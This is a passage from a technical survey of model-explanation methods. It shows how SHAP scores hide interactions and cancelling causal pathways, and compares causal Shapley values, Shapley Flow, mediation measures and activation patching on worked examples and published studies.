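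The bracket is the amount by which i's contribution changes when j becomes known. The decomposition recovers some of what ordinary SHAP scores lose. In the "exactly one is on" model with baseline (0,0), SHAP scores each input 0 when both are on, while the decomposition gives each input a main effect of +1 and the pair an interaction of −2. For the patient with a fever and a cough, the decomposition gives +5 for each symptom and −8 for the pair, while SHAP gave each symptom +1.

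The sizes of the main effect and the interaction depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the x and z example is x = 0 and z = 0 instead of the whole dataset, then at x = 1 and z = 1 the main effect of x is −1 and the interaction is +2. These are the values of the two terms when the function is written as −x + 2xz. An analyst who reports a main effect therefore has to state the baseline, as with SHAP.

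Asashiba and colleagues fit a decomposition directly to a model's predictions. Their software fits main effects and pairwise interactions by minimizing the squared error, with each interaction constrained to average to zero when either of its features is held fixed. It also reports the share of variation that the fitted terms miss. For a neural network with ten features, that share was 0.1% on the training data and 0.5% on new data. The test was favourable because the true function contained no interactions of more than two features.

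Pairwise scores mix together effects that depend on three or more features, just as ordinary SHAP mixes together effects that depend on pairs. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP is guaranteed to support correct conclusions about a class of models only if the models contain no interactions, and that scores for groups of up to k features are sufficient only if there are no interactions among more than k features.

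One proposed check based on this result is to train a generalized additive model, which is a sum of one-feature curves, and compare its accuracy with that of the black-box model. A large gap suggests that the black box relies on interactions that SHAP scores would hide. On a dataset about forest cover, a neural network classified 80.4% of cases correctly and the additive model 72.4%. On photographs of 200 bird species, a standard image classifier reached 65.0%, while a model that added up evidence from separate patches reached 33.2%. The gap is only indirect evidence, since the additive model could also do worse because it is harder to train.

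### Aumann-SHAP and the sign of cholesterol

After measuring an interaction, analysts may still want to divide it among its features. An equal split can never give the features opposite signs. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) instead proposes a split that depends on how the interaction grows as the features change.

Their method explains the difference between two cases, such as a healthy patient and a patient with heart disease. For two features, let s and t be the fractions of the way each has moved from its old value to its new one, and let $g(s,t)$ be the model's output. The interaction at that point is

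$$r(s,t) = g(s,t) - g(s,0) - g(0,t) + g(0,0).$$

It is zero until both features have moved, and at (1,1) it equals the full interaction. The method divides each feature's move into small steps, treats each step as a player in a Shapley calculation, and adds up the scores of each feature's steps. For a smooth model and very small steps, the share of the feature that moves with s approaches

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial r}{\partial s}(\tau, \tau)\,d\tau,$$

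which is the growth in the interaction due to that feature when both features move at the same pace.

Belahcen and Mussard test this on the model $x_1 x_2^2 + x_3$, with every feature moving from 0 to 1. The interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, and the formula gives one third to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$. With 50 steps per feature, the software gives 0.333 and 0.667, while an equal split would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ a half each. They call the one-third and two-thirds split the ground truth, but it is correct only if one already accepts the formula, so the test shows that the software calculates the formula correctly.

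They then apply the method to a heart-disease dataset of 303 patients, using a model built from decision trees. They compare a patient without heart disease with one who has it:

| Feature | Patient without disease | Patient with disease | Equal split | Aumann-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol | 240 | 258 | +0.0034 | −0.0044 |
| Maximum heart rate | 171 | 157 | +0.0034 | +0.0069 |
| ST depression (an electrocardiogram reading) | 0.9 | 2.6 | +0.0034 | +0.0077 |

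The three-way interaction is 0.0103 in both columns, apart from rounding. Belahcen and Mussard conclude that cholesterol suppresses the interaction, that the equal split gets its sign wrong, and that this could misdirect treatment.

The new sign may be a correct result of their formula, but it doesn't have the practical meaning they give it. Suppose the interaction is $r(s,t) = st(6 - 5s)$, which ends at 1. The formula gives −1/3 to the first feature and +4/3 to the second. Increasing s alone raises the interaction until s = 0.6 and then lowers it, and the decrease counts for more because t is larger by then. But if the second feature is already at 1, moving the first from 0 to 1 raises the interaction from 0 to 1. A feature can therefore have a negative share even though its complete move is necessary for the interaction.

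Likewise, resetting cholesterol to 240 in the model's input while leaving the other two values at 157 and 2.6 would remove the whole three-way interaction of +0.0103. The predicted risk might still go up or down, because cholesterol also has a main effect and takes part in pairwise interactions.

Belahcen and Mussard could test whether the negative sign correctly describes the model by plotting the interaction as cholesterol rises from 240 to 258, with the other features partway through their own changes. They could also check that the sign stays negative with finer steps, retrained models and other pairs of patients. This second check is especially important because their proof about small steps covers smooth models, and a decision-tree model's output changes in jumps. None of these checks would show what cholesterol does to patients, which would require evidence from interventions.

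One of their experiments does compare the methods by an outside standard. They turned an image of a 1 into a 7 by changing pixels in order of their scores. The classifier gave the 7 a probability of at least one half after 4 changes with the new method and after 5 with the equal split. This is a small advantage on one pair of images, and the experiment tests the ranking of pixels rather than the signs of their scores.

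### Feature-Function Curvature Analysis

Queries are enough for all the methods so far. Feature-Function Curvature Analysis, which Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, propose for neural networks and other smooth models, also needs the model's derivatives. It gives each feature four scores, averaged over the data:

| Score | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
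| Impact | Mean of $\lvert\partial f/\partial x_i\rvert$ | How steep is the effect? |
| Volatility | Variance of $\partial f/\partial x_i$ | How much does the slope vary between cases? |
| Non-linearity | Mean of $\lvert\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2\rvert$ | How curved is the effect? |
| Interaction | Sum over other features j of the mean of $\lvert\partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j\rvert$ | How much does the slope depend on other features? |

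Many networks use rectified linear units, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The method temporarily replaces these units with a smooth approximation, so the scores describe a slightly different function from the original network's.

Najafi and colleagues tested the interaction score on invented loan data in which credit history mattered almost entirely through its interaction with recent credit inquiries. SHAP gave credit history an importance of 7.56, similar to that of a feature with a simple direct effect, but the interaction score distinguished the two features. When the researchers generated new data without the inquiries and retrained the model, the SHAP importance of credit history fell to 0.44, which confirms that the interaction was the source of its importance.

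In another experiment, the researchers used the scores to improve a linear model of a dataset built from curved effects and interactions. The original model explained only 0.9% of the variance. The scores pointed to one curved feature and one interacting pair, and adding the square of that feature and the product of the pair raised the explained variance to 69.7%. The researchers compared the new model only with the original, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores are better than other ways of finding interactions.

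The scores are less useful for finding effects that change sign. If we treat $x(2z-1)$ as a smooth function, the slope for x is +1 or −1, and the slope for z is 0 or 2. Both features get an impact of 1, a volatility of 1, a non-linearity of 0 and an interaction of 2, even though only the effect of x changes sign. An analyst would have to look at the signed slopes or at ICE curves.

### Two additive routes leave no interaction

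All of these methods look for features whose effects vary, so they cannot detect two routes that cancel in the same way for everyone.

In the running example with X and M, the model is $0.4x - 0.76m$. Every ICE curve for X is a straight line with a slope of 0.4, and so are the partial dependence and ALE curves. GADGET does not divide the data, the interaction based on marginal values is zero, and Feature-Function Curvature Analysis gives a volatility and an interaction of zero. If X causes M, X still acts through opposing pathways of +0.40 and −0.38. These methods also cannot detect the cancelling routes inside network A, because the network has a single input.

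This also limits the check that Enouen and Liu suggest. An additive model would match the running example's model perfectly, so the analyst would see no gap in accuracy. A model that passes the check has no interactions between inputs for SHAP to obscure, but it may still contain routes that cancel.

Conditional values can make an interaction method show an interaction that isn't in the model. For the case with x = 1 and m = 0.5, they give an interaction of 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.30, even though the model only adds the two features. The 0.30 comes from the correlation between X and M.

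## Explanations built on a causal diagram

Routes that cancel in the same way for everyone leave no trace in a model's outputs, so separating them requires outside information. Analysts usually supply this with a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In the running example, one arrow goes from X to M.

The arrow shows which feature responds when the other is changed. If X causes M, setting X to 1 by intervention, written do(X = 1), moves the average of M from 0 to 0.5, while do(M = 0.5) leaves the average of X at 0. The analyst takes the direction of causation from the diagram and estimates the size of the response from the data. Methods that use the same diagram can still give X different attributions because they divide the effect differently.

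### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the Shapley formula but change the value of a coalition to

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid \text{do}(X_S = x_S)].$$

The known features take their values by intervention, and the unknown ones respond according to the diagram. In the running example, setting X alone gives an average output of 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.02. Setting M alone gives −0.38, because X does not respond to M. Setting both gives 0.02.

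Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution in two. The direct part is the change in average output when the feature takes its value and the features that are still unknown keep their old distribution. The indirect part is the further change when those unknown features respond. With two features there are two orders to average over:

| Order | X: direct | X: indirect | M |
|---|---|---|---|
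| X first, then M | +0.40 | −0.38 | 0 |
| M first, then X | +0.40 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Average | +0.40 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

X therefore scores 0.21 and M scores −0.19. The indirect part of X's score is half of the true −0.38 because X can act through M in only one of the two orders. When M goes first, the intervention has already fixed it at 0.5, so X can't change it, and M gets credit for the whole −0.38.

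Heskes and colleagues derive the same even split for a linear model that uses only the second of two features. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives another example, a chain in which X affects the outcome only through M. In its calculation, X and M each get 0.25, although setting X alone would produce the whole change of 0.5.

The one-half share also depends on which variables the diagram includes. Suppose the analyst adds a variable between X and M that the model ignores. X then gets credit for its indirect effect only when it comes before both later variables, which happens in a third of the orders. The indirect part shrinks from −0.19 to about −0.13, although the model and the world are unchanged. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) makes the general objection that a feature can lose importance just because the diagram includes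 more of the variables it affects.

The split gets the signs right and shows that X works in two directions, but −0.19 is not the effect of X through M. The sum is also easy to misread as the total effect of X. Heskes and colleagues say each score is meant to estimate a feature's total effect on the prediction, yet X scores 0.21 and its total effect is 0.02.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Another option is to give weight only to orders that place known causes before their effects. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) does this in its main version. It gives up the symmetry axiom, which treats all features alike, but keeps the other three, and it uses conditional expectations instead of interventions.

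In the running example, only the order "X first, then M" remains. X scores 0.02, its total effect, and M scores 0. The split from Heskes and colleagues divides X's score into a direct part of 0.40 and an indirect part of −0.38, both at full size. But an analyst who reports only the asymmetric value of 0.02 again hides the two opposing effects.

M scores 0 because its value is exactly what we would expect given X. If m were 1.5 instead of 0.5, M would score −0.76 for the one unit that X does not explain. Frye and colleagues also describe a reversed version that puts effects before causes and so favours immediate causes. It gives M −0.30 and X 0.32, but neither number is a pathway effect.

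The table shows the results of both methods for the three worlds that produce the same data, assuming the analyst has the right diagram for each. Ordinary SHAP and LIME scores are the same in all three.

| World | Causal: X | Causal: M | Asymmetric: X | Asymmetric: M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes M | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |
| M causes X | 0.36 | −0.34 | 0.32 | −0.30 |
| Hidden common cause | 0.40 | −0.38 | 0.17 | −0.15 |

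When a hidden common cause links X and M, the causal scores correctly reduce to the marginal ones. The asymmetric scores reduce to the conditional ones, which still change the distribution of M when X becomes known. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* attributes this to conditional averaging, which treats the known feature as a cause of the unknown one, regardless of which is known.

Frye and colleagues tried their method on census data, with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model uses. Sex accounted for roughly 3% of the accuracy. That figure combines every route from sex to the prediction, so it would have been near zero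 if strong routes had cancelled each other.

Asymmetric values can change when an arrow with no effect is added to the diagram. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, with all four input combinations equally common. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first input and 1/2 for the second, while the causal values don't change.

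The researchers recommend asymmetric values when events have a clear order in time, and symmetric ones when the diagram might be wrong. Their example with real data is a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., applied to two days of about 13 °C, one in October and one in December. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, so its two explanations were nearly the same. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and causal Shapley values gave credit to both season and temperature. The researchers find the causal Shapley values the most natural, but nobody knows the correct scores for those days, and they say user studies still need to test whether the explanations match what people need.

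Neither method requires a complete diagram. *shapr* (2025) describes software that accepts a partial order, in which the user puts features of unknown order into one group. For causal values, the user must also say whether a hidden common cause produced the correlations within each group. Setting one feature changes the others in its group if the features influence each other, but not if their correlations come from a hidden common cause.

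### Crediting arrows instead of variables

Both methods score variables, so the −0.38 that passes through both X and M has to be credited to one or split between them. Shapley Flow avoids this by giving credit to the arrows in the diagram. The diagram includes the model's output, so the running example has three main arrows: X to the output, X to M, and M to the output.

The method explains the difference between the case and a background case. Removing an arrow means that the variable at its head goes on seeing the old, background value of the variable at its tail. The algorithm works as follows:

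1. Start with every variable at its background value.
2. Put the arrows that leave each variable in a random order.
3. Follow the arrows one at a time from the starting variables, passing on the new values and going all the way to the output before turning back.
4. Each time a path reaches the output, credit the change in output to that path and to every arrow on it.
5. Average over the possible orders.

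With x = 0 and m = 0 as the background, the direct arrow gets a credit of 0.40, and both arrows on the path through M get −0.38. The order makes no difference because the model is linear. These credits equal the direct and indirect effects, and the total credit leaving X is 0.02, the same as its asymmetric value.

The diagram also has a noise variable that feeds into M and represents everything about M that X doesn't explain. This noise is zero at m = 0.5. At m = 1.5, marginal SHAP gives M a single score of −1.14, which doesn't show where M's value came from. Shapley Flow splits the same total into −0.38 on the path from X and −0.76 on the path from the noise.

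Separating the noise requires an assumption about how it enters, in this case that it is added to 0.5X. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) proposes DAG-SHAP, a newer method that also intervenes on arrows, and notes that a diagram and observational data generally do not determine such noise terms.

Shapley Flow needs a convention for dividing credit when routes work only in combination. In Pearl's example of the drug that works only with aspirin, recovery occurs only once the second route opens, so that route gets the credit. Each route opens second in half of the orderings, so each gets half of the credit overall, which differs from both Pearl's answer and Kenny's.

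A single arrow's score can also hide opposing effects. Wang and colleagues show that their method gives the same scores as SHAP when no feature affects another. In the "exactly one is on" model with baseline (0,0), both arrows therefore score 0 when both inputs are on, because each score averages contributions of +1 and −1. The method separates only the routes in the diagram, and because it satisfies implementation invariance, it can't distinguish network A from network B.

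Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on linear models with linearly related features, where they could calculate the true effects. Across 1,000 test cases, it had no error on direct or indirect effects, for both a random synthetic diagram and a national nutrition survey. Marginal SHAP also had no error on direct effects, but its average error on indirect effects was 1.1 for the synthetic diagram and 0.8 for the survey. Asymmetric values had errors on both kinds of effect. The true effects were calculated from the same diagram that Shapley Flow used, so the test confirms the method's arithmetic but doesn't check whether the diagram was right.

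Conditional SHAP also reversed the sign of age's effect in the survey data. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old background case, it gave age a score of −0.26 in a mortality model, as if being older were protective. Marginal SHAP gave +0.10 and asymmetric values gave +0.16. The negative score comes from orders in which serum magnesium is known before age. This person's magnesium level suggests someone older than 40, so learning the true age lowers the predicted risk. Asymmetric values exclude those orders because age is a starting point in the diagram. Shapley Flow showed that age raised the predicted risk both directly and through blood pressure.

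The method requires a complete diagram. Wang and colleagues drew theirs from their own limited knowledge and call it an oversimplification.

### Scoring paths for a single variable

Users often care about only one variable, such as a treatment or an applicant's ethnicity. *PWSHAP* (Ter-Minassian, Clivio et al., 2023) introduces Path-Wise Shapley effects for a binary variable of this kind. The method combines a causal diagram supplied by the user with conditional Shapley values to find the variable's effects along causal pathways.

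A version of the running example in which X is either 0 or 1 shows why a binary variable helps. Let p be the probability that X = 1 given the features already known. When x = 1 joins them, its conditional contribution is

$$(1 - p)\,\bigl(E[f \mid X = 1, \text{known}] - E[f \mid X = 0, \text{known}]\bigr).$$

Dividing by 1 − p leaves a comparison between the two values of X. This comparison gives 0.02, the total effect, when nothing else is known, and 0.40, the direct effect, when M is known. The difference, −0.38, is the effect through M. An ordinary Shapley value averages these contributions, while a path-wise analysis reports them separately and uses the diagram to interpret the difference. If M caused X instead, the same subtraction would only measure how much M distorts the comparison.

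Ter-Minassian and colleagues prove bounds on the error of their estimates. They also show that if the experimenter assigned the variable at random, the method can measure how the variable's effect in a particular case changes with other features.

### Causal integrated gradients

The Shapley-based methods become slow with many features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* instead adapts integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case. The adapted version lets each feature's movement along the path depend on its causes. It fits a simple model to predict each feature from its causes in the diagram, and treats the remainder as the feature's own movement.

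In the running example, X moves from 0 to 1. Its direct part is the model's slope for X times that movement, or 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Its indirect part is the slope for M times the response of M to X, or −0.76 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.38. M has no movement of its own because X accounts for all of it, so M scores 0. The table compares the methods:

| Method | X: direct | X: through M | Score of X | Score of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
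| Marginal SHAP | +0.40 | none | +0.40 | −0.38 |
| Causal Shapley values | +0.40 | −0.19 | +0.21 | −0.19 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | +0.40 | −0.38 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Shapley Flow | +0.40 | −0.38 | +0.02 | −0.38, passed on from X |
| Causal integrated gradients | +0.40 | −0.38 | +0.02 | 0 |

The basic formula covers indirect effects that pass through one arrow between features, and longer routes need extra terms. On synthetic data with known causal effects, the method's rankings of the starting variables matched the true ranking almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values were nearly as accurate but took hours instead of minutes. The method also ran on data covering thousands of genes, where causal Shapley values were not feasible. In real blood cells treated with interferon, it ranked the regulator genes that respond to the treatment higher than DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks)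 and integrated gradients did. Those two methods were better at picking out the genes whose activity changed most.

All of these tests measure the ranking of total scores, not the direct and indirect parts separately. With a total score of 0.02, X would rank near the bottom by size, so an analyst looking for opposing pathways has to print both parts.

### How much of the effect cancels

Analysts traditionally summarize how the direct and indirect effects relate with a single number, the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. When both effects have the same sign, it is the share of the total that passes through the mediator. When the signs differ, it can be negative or greater than 1, and its magnitude grows without limit as the total approaches zero. In the running example, it is −0.38/0.02 = −19.

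Sium and colleagues propose two measures that always lie between 0 and 1. Write DE, IE and TE for the direct, indirect and total effects. Then

$$\text{mediated magnitude share} = \frac{|IE|}{|DE| + |IE|}, \qquad \text{degree of suppression} = 1 - \frac{|TE|}{|DE| + |IE|}.$$

The mediated magnitude share is the fraction of the two routes' combined size that belongs to the indirect route. It equals the proportion mediated when both routes have the same sign. The degree of suppression is the fraction of the combined size that cancels. In the running example, the share is 0.49 and the degree of suppression is 0.97, so the routes are almost equally strong and nearly all of their combined size cancels.

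To see how the measures behave as estimates, Sium and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets of 500 cases from the system behind the running example:

| Measure | True value | Lowest estimate | Median estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion mediated | −19 | −13,785 | −4.38 | 24,333 |
| Mediated magnitude share | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Degree of suppression | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

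The proportion mediated was useless here because small errors often changed the sign of the total effect. The new measures did much better, though part of the improvement is automatic because they must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how large their errors can be.

For ATLAS, the steroid-prevention trial, the proportion mediated is −0.30, the mediated magnitude share is 0.19 and the degree of suppression is 0.38. The added reasons for use were therefore the weaker route, but 38% of the two routes' combined size cancelled out. These figures come from published point estimates, so they come without a margin of error. Sium and colleagues advise reporting the direct and indirect effects as well, because the new measures discard their signs.

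The degree of suppression can be low even when unmeasured pathways oppose each other. In the invented example with blood pressure and inflammation, the degree of suppression is 0.88 when the analysis includes both mediators and 0 when it includes neither.

The same problem occurs in software agents that take several steps to reach a decision. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) had planned to rank steps by their mediated effect divided by their total effect. In one worked case, a step with a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40 has a ratio of 4/3, so it ranks above a step that acts only through later steps, whose ratio is 1. Mahale leaves steps whose direct and mediated effects have opposite signs out of the ranking and reports how many there are. The mediated magnitude share would be 0.8 for the first step and 1 for the second, which would correctly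 rank the fully mediated step higher.

Mahale also shows that a step can be active even when its total effect is exactly zero. In a simulated chain, the direct and mediated effects of the step that retrieves the deciding information cancel in about one run in ten. In those runs, the step's direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25.

### Race and mortgage denials

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) compares a causal split with a SHAP score on 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, 82,721 from white applicants and 6,744 from Black applicants. Lenders denied 9.5% of the white applicants and 17.0% of the Black applicants. The mediators are debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income, and credit score.

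The direct effect is the difference in denial rates between Black and white applicants when the financial variables of both groups follow the distribution among white applicants from similar neighbourhoods. The indirect effect is the change in denial rates when race stays fixed and the financial variables shift from the white distribution to the Black one. Rajamanickam estimated both on a sample of 30,000 applications, combining a model of denials with models of how race relates to neighbourhood and finances. This combination is meant to keep the estimate right if one part is wrong. Each model makes predictions only for applications it was not trained on.

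| Quantity | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 7.9 | not given |
| Direct effect | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect effect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| SHAP score for race | 0.8 | not given |

If the estimates are right, about three-quarters of the gap would remain even if lenders stopped responding to race itself. The SHAP score does not show this, because when a model takes the financial variables as inputs, SHAP credits their influence to them. The two routes have the same sign, so the degree of suppression is zero. The study is therefore an example of SHAP failing to separate pathways that do not cancel.

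Rajamanickam also concludes that SHAP understates the direct effect, but 0.8 is well inside the interval from 0.1 to 3.6. The SHAP score also describes a classifier that Rajamanickam trained to predict denials, whereas the 1.9 describes the lenders' actual decisions.

The split depends on strong assumptions. One is that, among applicants from similar neighbourhoods, nothing unmeasured is related to race and affects finances or denials. Rajamanickam claims that the method tolerates unmeasured causes that finances and denials share, such as inherited wealth. The proof doesn't support this, because it assumes that the denial rate among people with certain finances equals the rate that would result from giving people those finances. A shared cause would make those rates differ.

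The credit scores are a second weakness. The public data do not contain them, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate when a loan was approved and from the stated reasons when it was denied. One of the mediators therefore contains information about the outcome. Rajamanickam expects the resulting error to make the indirect effect look smaller, but an error that depends on the outcome could easily make it look larger instead. The study shows convincingly what SHAP leaves out, but its exact figures of 1.9 and 6.1 are much less convincing.

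### Genes and tumour stage

A common test of whether genes matter for a prognosis is to remove them from a model and measure how much accuracy it loses. This can understate their importance if they act partly through tumour stage, because the model can still use the stage to predict the outcome. To address this in colorectal cancer, *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) uses asymmetric values that place genes before tumour stage.

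They predicted relapse-free survival from data on 845 patients and measured accuracy by the C-index, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients. Removing the genes lowered it only from 0.754 to 0.731. The Shapley values divide the 0.254 above guessing among the features:

| Feature | Ordinary values | Asymmetric values |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
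| Sex, age and tumour site | 0.033 | 0.019 |

Placing genes first in the assumed order moves part of the credit from tumour stage to them. The 0.173 still combines the route through tumour stage with all the others. It measures a contribution to accuracy, so it also can't show whether a route raises or lowers the risk of relapse. The researchers warn against reading the values causally without further assumptions. They preferred asymmetric to causal values because they did not know whether the correlations between genes and the other features came from hidden common causes.

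### Effects on the prediction and on the outcome

The Shapley-based methods and causal integrated gradients explain the model's prediction rather than the outcome itself. This makes no difference in the running example, because the model has learned the outcome equation exactly, but in general explaining a prediction and explaining an outcome require different assumptions.

An analyst explaining the prediction already knows how the output depends on X and M, and needs to estimate only the effect of X on M. Explaining the real outcome, Y, also requires an estimate of the effect of M on Y. A hidden variable that affects both M and Y can distort this second estimate without distorting the estimate of X's effect on M.

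Suppose such a variable exists, so that the unexplained parts of M and Y are correlated. The table shows what the true effects on the outcome would be in each case. All four cases produce the same data and the same trained model.

| Correlation of the unexplained parts | True direct effect of X on Y | True indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.45 | +0.65 | −0.63 | +0.02 |
| 0 | +0.40 | −0.38 | +0.02 |
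| −0.45 | +0.15 | −0.13 | +0.02 |
| −0.61 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |

In the last row, M has no effect on Y, so X has no opposing pathways to Y. Raising X would still move the model's prediction by +0.40 directly and by −0.38 through M, because the model uses M as a predictor. Shapley Flow would correctly report both routes to the prediction, but a reader would be wrong to interpret them as routes to the outcome. Even a randomized trial of X would not show whether X has opposing effects on the outcome, since it would measure only the total effect of 0.02.

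### If the diagram is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that their explanations depend on the assumptions in the diagram. If M causes X but the analyst draws the arrow from X to M, Shapley Flow assigns −0.38 to a route from X through M that doesn't exist, and no test on the data would reveal the mistake.

Wang and colleagues reply that existing methods already make causal assumptions without stating them, and that using marginal SHAP amounts to assuming a diagram in which no feature affects another. This is a good reply to anyone who reads SHAP scores as effects in the world, but it is less convincing for someone who only wants to know how the model responds to edited inputs, because that person needs no diagram.

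*Causal Integrated Gradients* reports that removing or reversing arrows in the causal diagram made its results worse, while adding false ones did almost no harm. This is probably because the fitted effect along a false arrow is close to zero when the two variables are unrelated. But a false arrow between correlated variables, such as X and M when a hidden cause links them, would still create a false route. The paper also notes that if a hidden cause affects a feature, the method counts that cause's influence as part of the feature's direct effect.

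Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. The table of correlations above is a simple version: a correlation of −0.61 would remove the opposing pathways, and someone who knows the subject can judge whether that is plausible. For the mortgage data, Rajamanickam uses the E-value. If RR is the effect as a ratio of risks, then

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}.$$

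A direct effect of 1.9 points on top of a denial rate of 9.5% is a risk ratio of about 1.2, which gives an E-value of 1.68. A hidden factor would have to be associated with both race and denial by risk ratios of at least 1.68 to explain the whole direct effect. Rajamanickam treats values well above 2 as robust, so 1.68 is modest. The lower end of the interval, 0.1 points, gives an E-value of only about 1.1, so a very weak hidden factor could make the direct effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

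The E-value measures how strong a hidden factor must be to explain away the result, but an analyst still has to judge whether such a factor exists. The E-value here covers only factors related to race and denial. It does not cover errors in the inferred credit scores, or shared causes of finances and denials, which could change how the gap divides between the two routes. It also assumes that the arrows in the diagram point the right way. An analyst who is unsure of a direction can repeat the calculation with each plausible diagram and report the range. In the running example, the total effect of X would range from 0.02 to 0.40.

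## Tracing internal routes by intervention

Routes inside a neural network are easier to check than causal diagrams of the world, which can be wrong and which analysts often can't test by experiment. The network's code specifies which units feed which, and anyone who has the network can set a unit to any value and run it again. Tracing routes is still difficult because there are so many units, and changing one can change what the others do.

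### Activation patching

Activation patching measures what an internal unit contributes by giving it the value it would have on a different input:

1. Choose two inputs: the case to explain, and a comparison input that leads to a different output.
2. Run the network on the comparison input and save every unit's activation, which is the value that the unit computes.
3. Run the network on the case, but overwrite one unit's activation with the saved value. Let everything that depends on this unit update.
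4. Subtract the new output from the original output.

If $x$ is the case, $x^*$ is the comparison input and $n(x^*)$ is the saved activation, then

$$\text{effect}(n) = Y(x) - Y\bigl(x \mid \text{do}(n := n(x^*))\bigr).$$

Network A computes ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), so its output at x = 1 is 1. Overwriting the first unit with its value at x = 0 changes the output to −2, so that unit's effect is +3. Overwriting the second unit in the same way changes the output to 3, so its effect is −2. Network B has a single unit with an effect of +1. Patching therefore distinguishes two networks that get identical scores from SHAP and LIME.

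An analyst looking for opposing routes has to keep the sign of each component's effect. Many researchers want to know only which components matter. For example, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) ranks components by the absolute size of their effects.

### Isolating one route

A unit inside a network mediates between the input and the output, and it can itself affect the output through several routes. Suppose unit u copies the input x, a later unit v computes 0.5u, and the output is 0.4u − 0.76v. These are the coefficients of the running example, but here both routes are inside the network. Patching u from its value at x = 0 to its value at x = 1 changes the output by only 0.02, because the direct effect of 0.4 is nearly cancelled by the effect of −0.38 through v.

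Path patching changes u along only one route. The effect is +0.40 if the output directly receives the new value of u while v keeps its old value, and −0.38 if v receives the new value of u while the direct connection keeps the old one.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced this technique for language models. They applied it to attention heads, components that copy information from one position in a text to another. To measure the effect of one head on a chosen receiver, such as a later head or the output, they did the following:

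1. Run the model on the original text and on a comparison text, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original text again with the head's activation from the comparison text. Freeze all other heads at their original values, so that the change can't travel through them.
3. Save the value that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the model on the original text once more, give the receiver the saved value, and let everything after it update.

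*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed the technique into a general way to state and test claims about which paths carry a behaviour.

### Heads that push against the right answer

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find opposing components in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. The model had to predict the next word after text such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Before conversion to probabilities, the model's score for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its score for the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

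For comparison, Wang and colleagues used the same sentences with three unrelated names. Patching the direct route from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first, then head number) to the output lowered the difference sharply. These heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output, so the researchers called them Name Mover Heads. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the difference. These heads also attend to names, but they lower the score of whichever name they attend to. The researchers guessed that they help the model hedge, which avoids large penalties when it is confidently wrong.

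*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more specific role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its score makes "war" more likely.

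To find out how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. This preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. The head makes the model more accurate on average, although it works against the right answer in the names task. A negative effect on one task therefore doesn't show that a component is defective. The researchers did not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word, or how strongly.

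The two groups of heads are also not independent. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover Heads, the score difference fell by only 5%. Some heads that had contributed little took over the copying, and the negative heads lowered the score difference less because there was less copying to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. An analyst who judged the Name Mover Heads by the 5% drop would badly underestimate their contribution.

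### Cancellation in fast approximations

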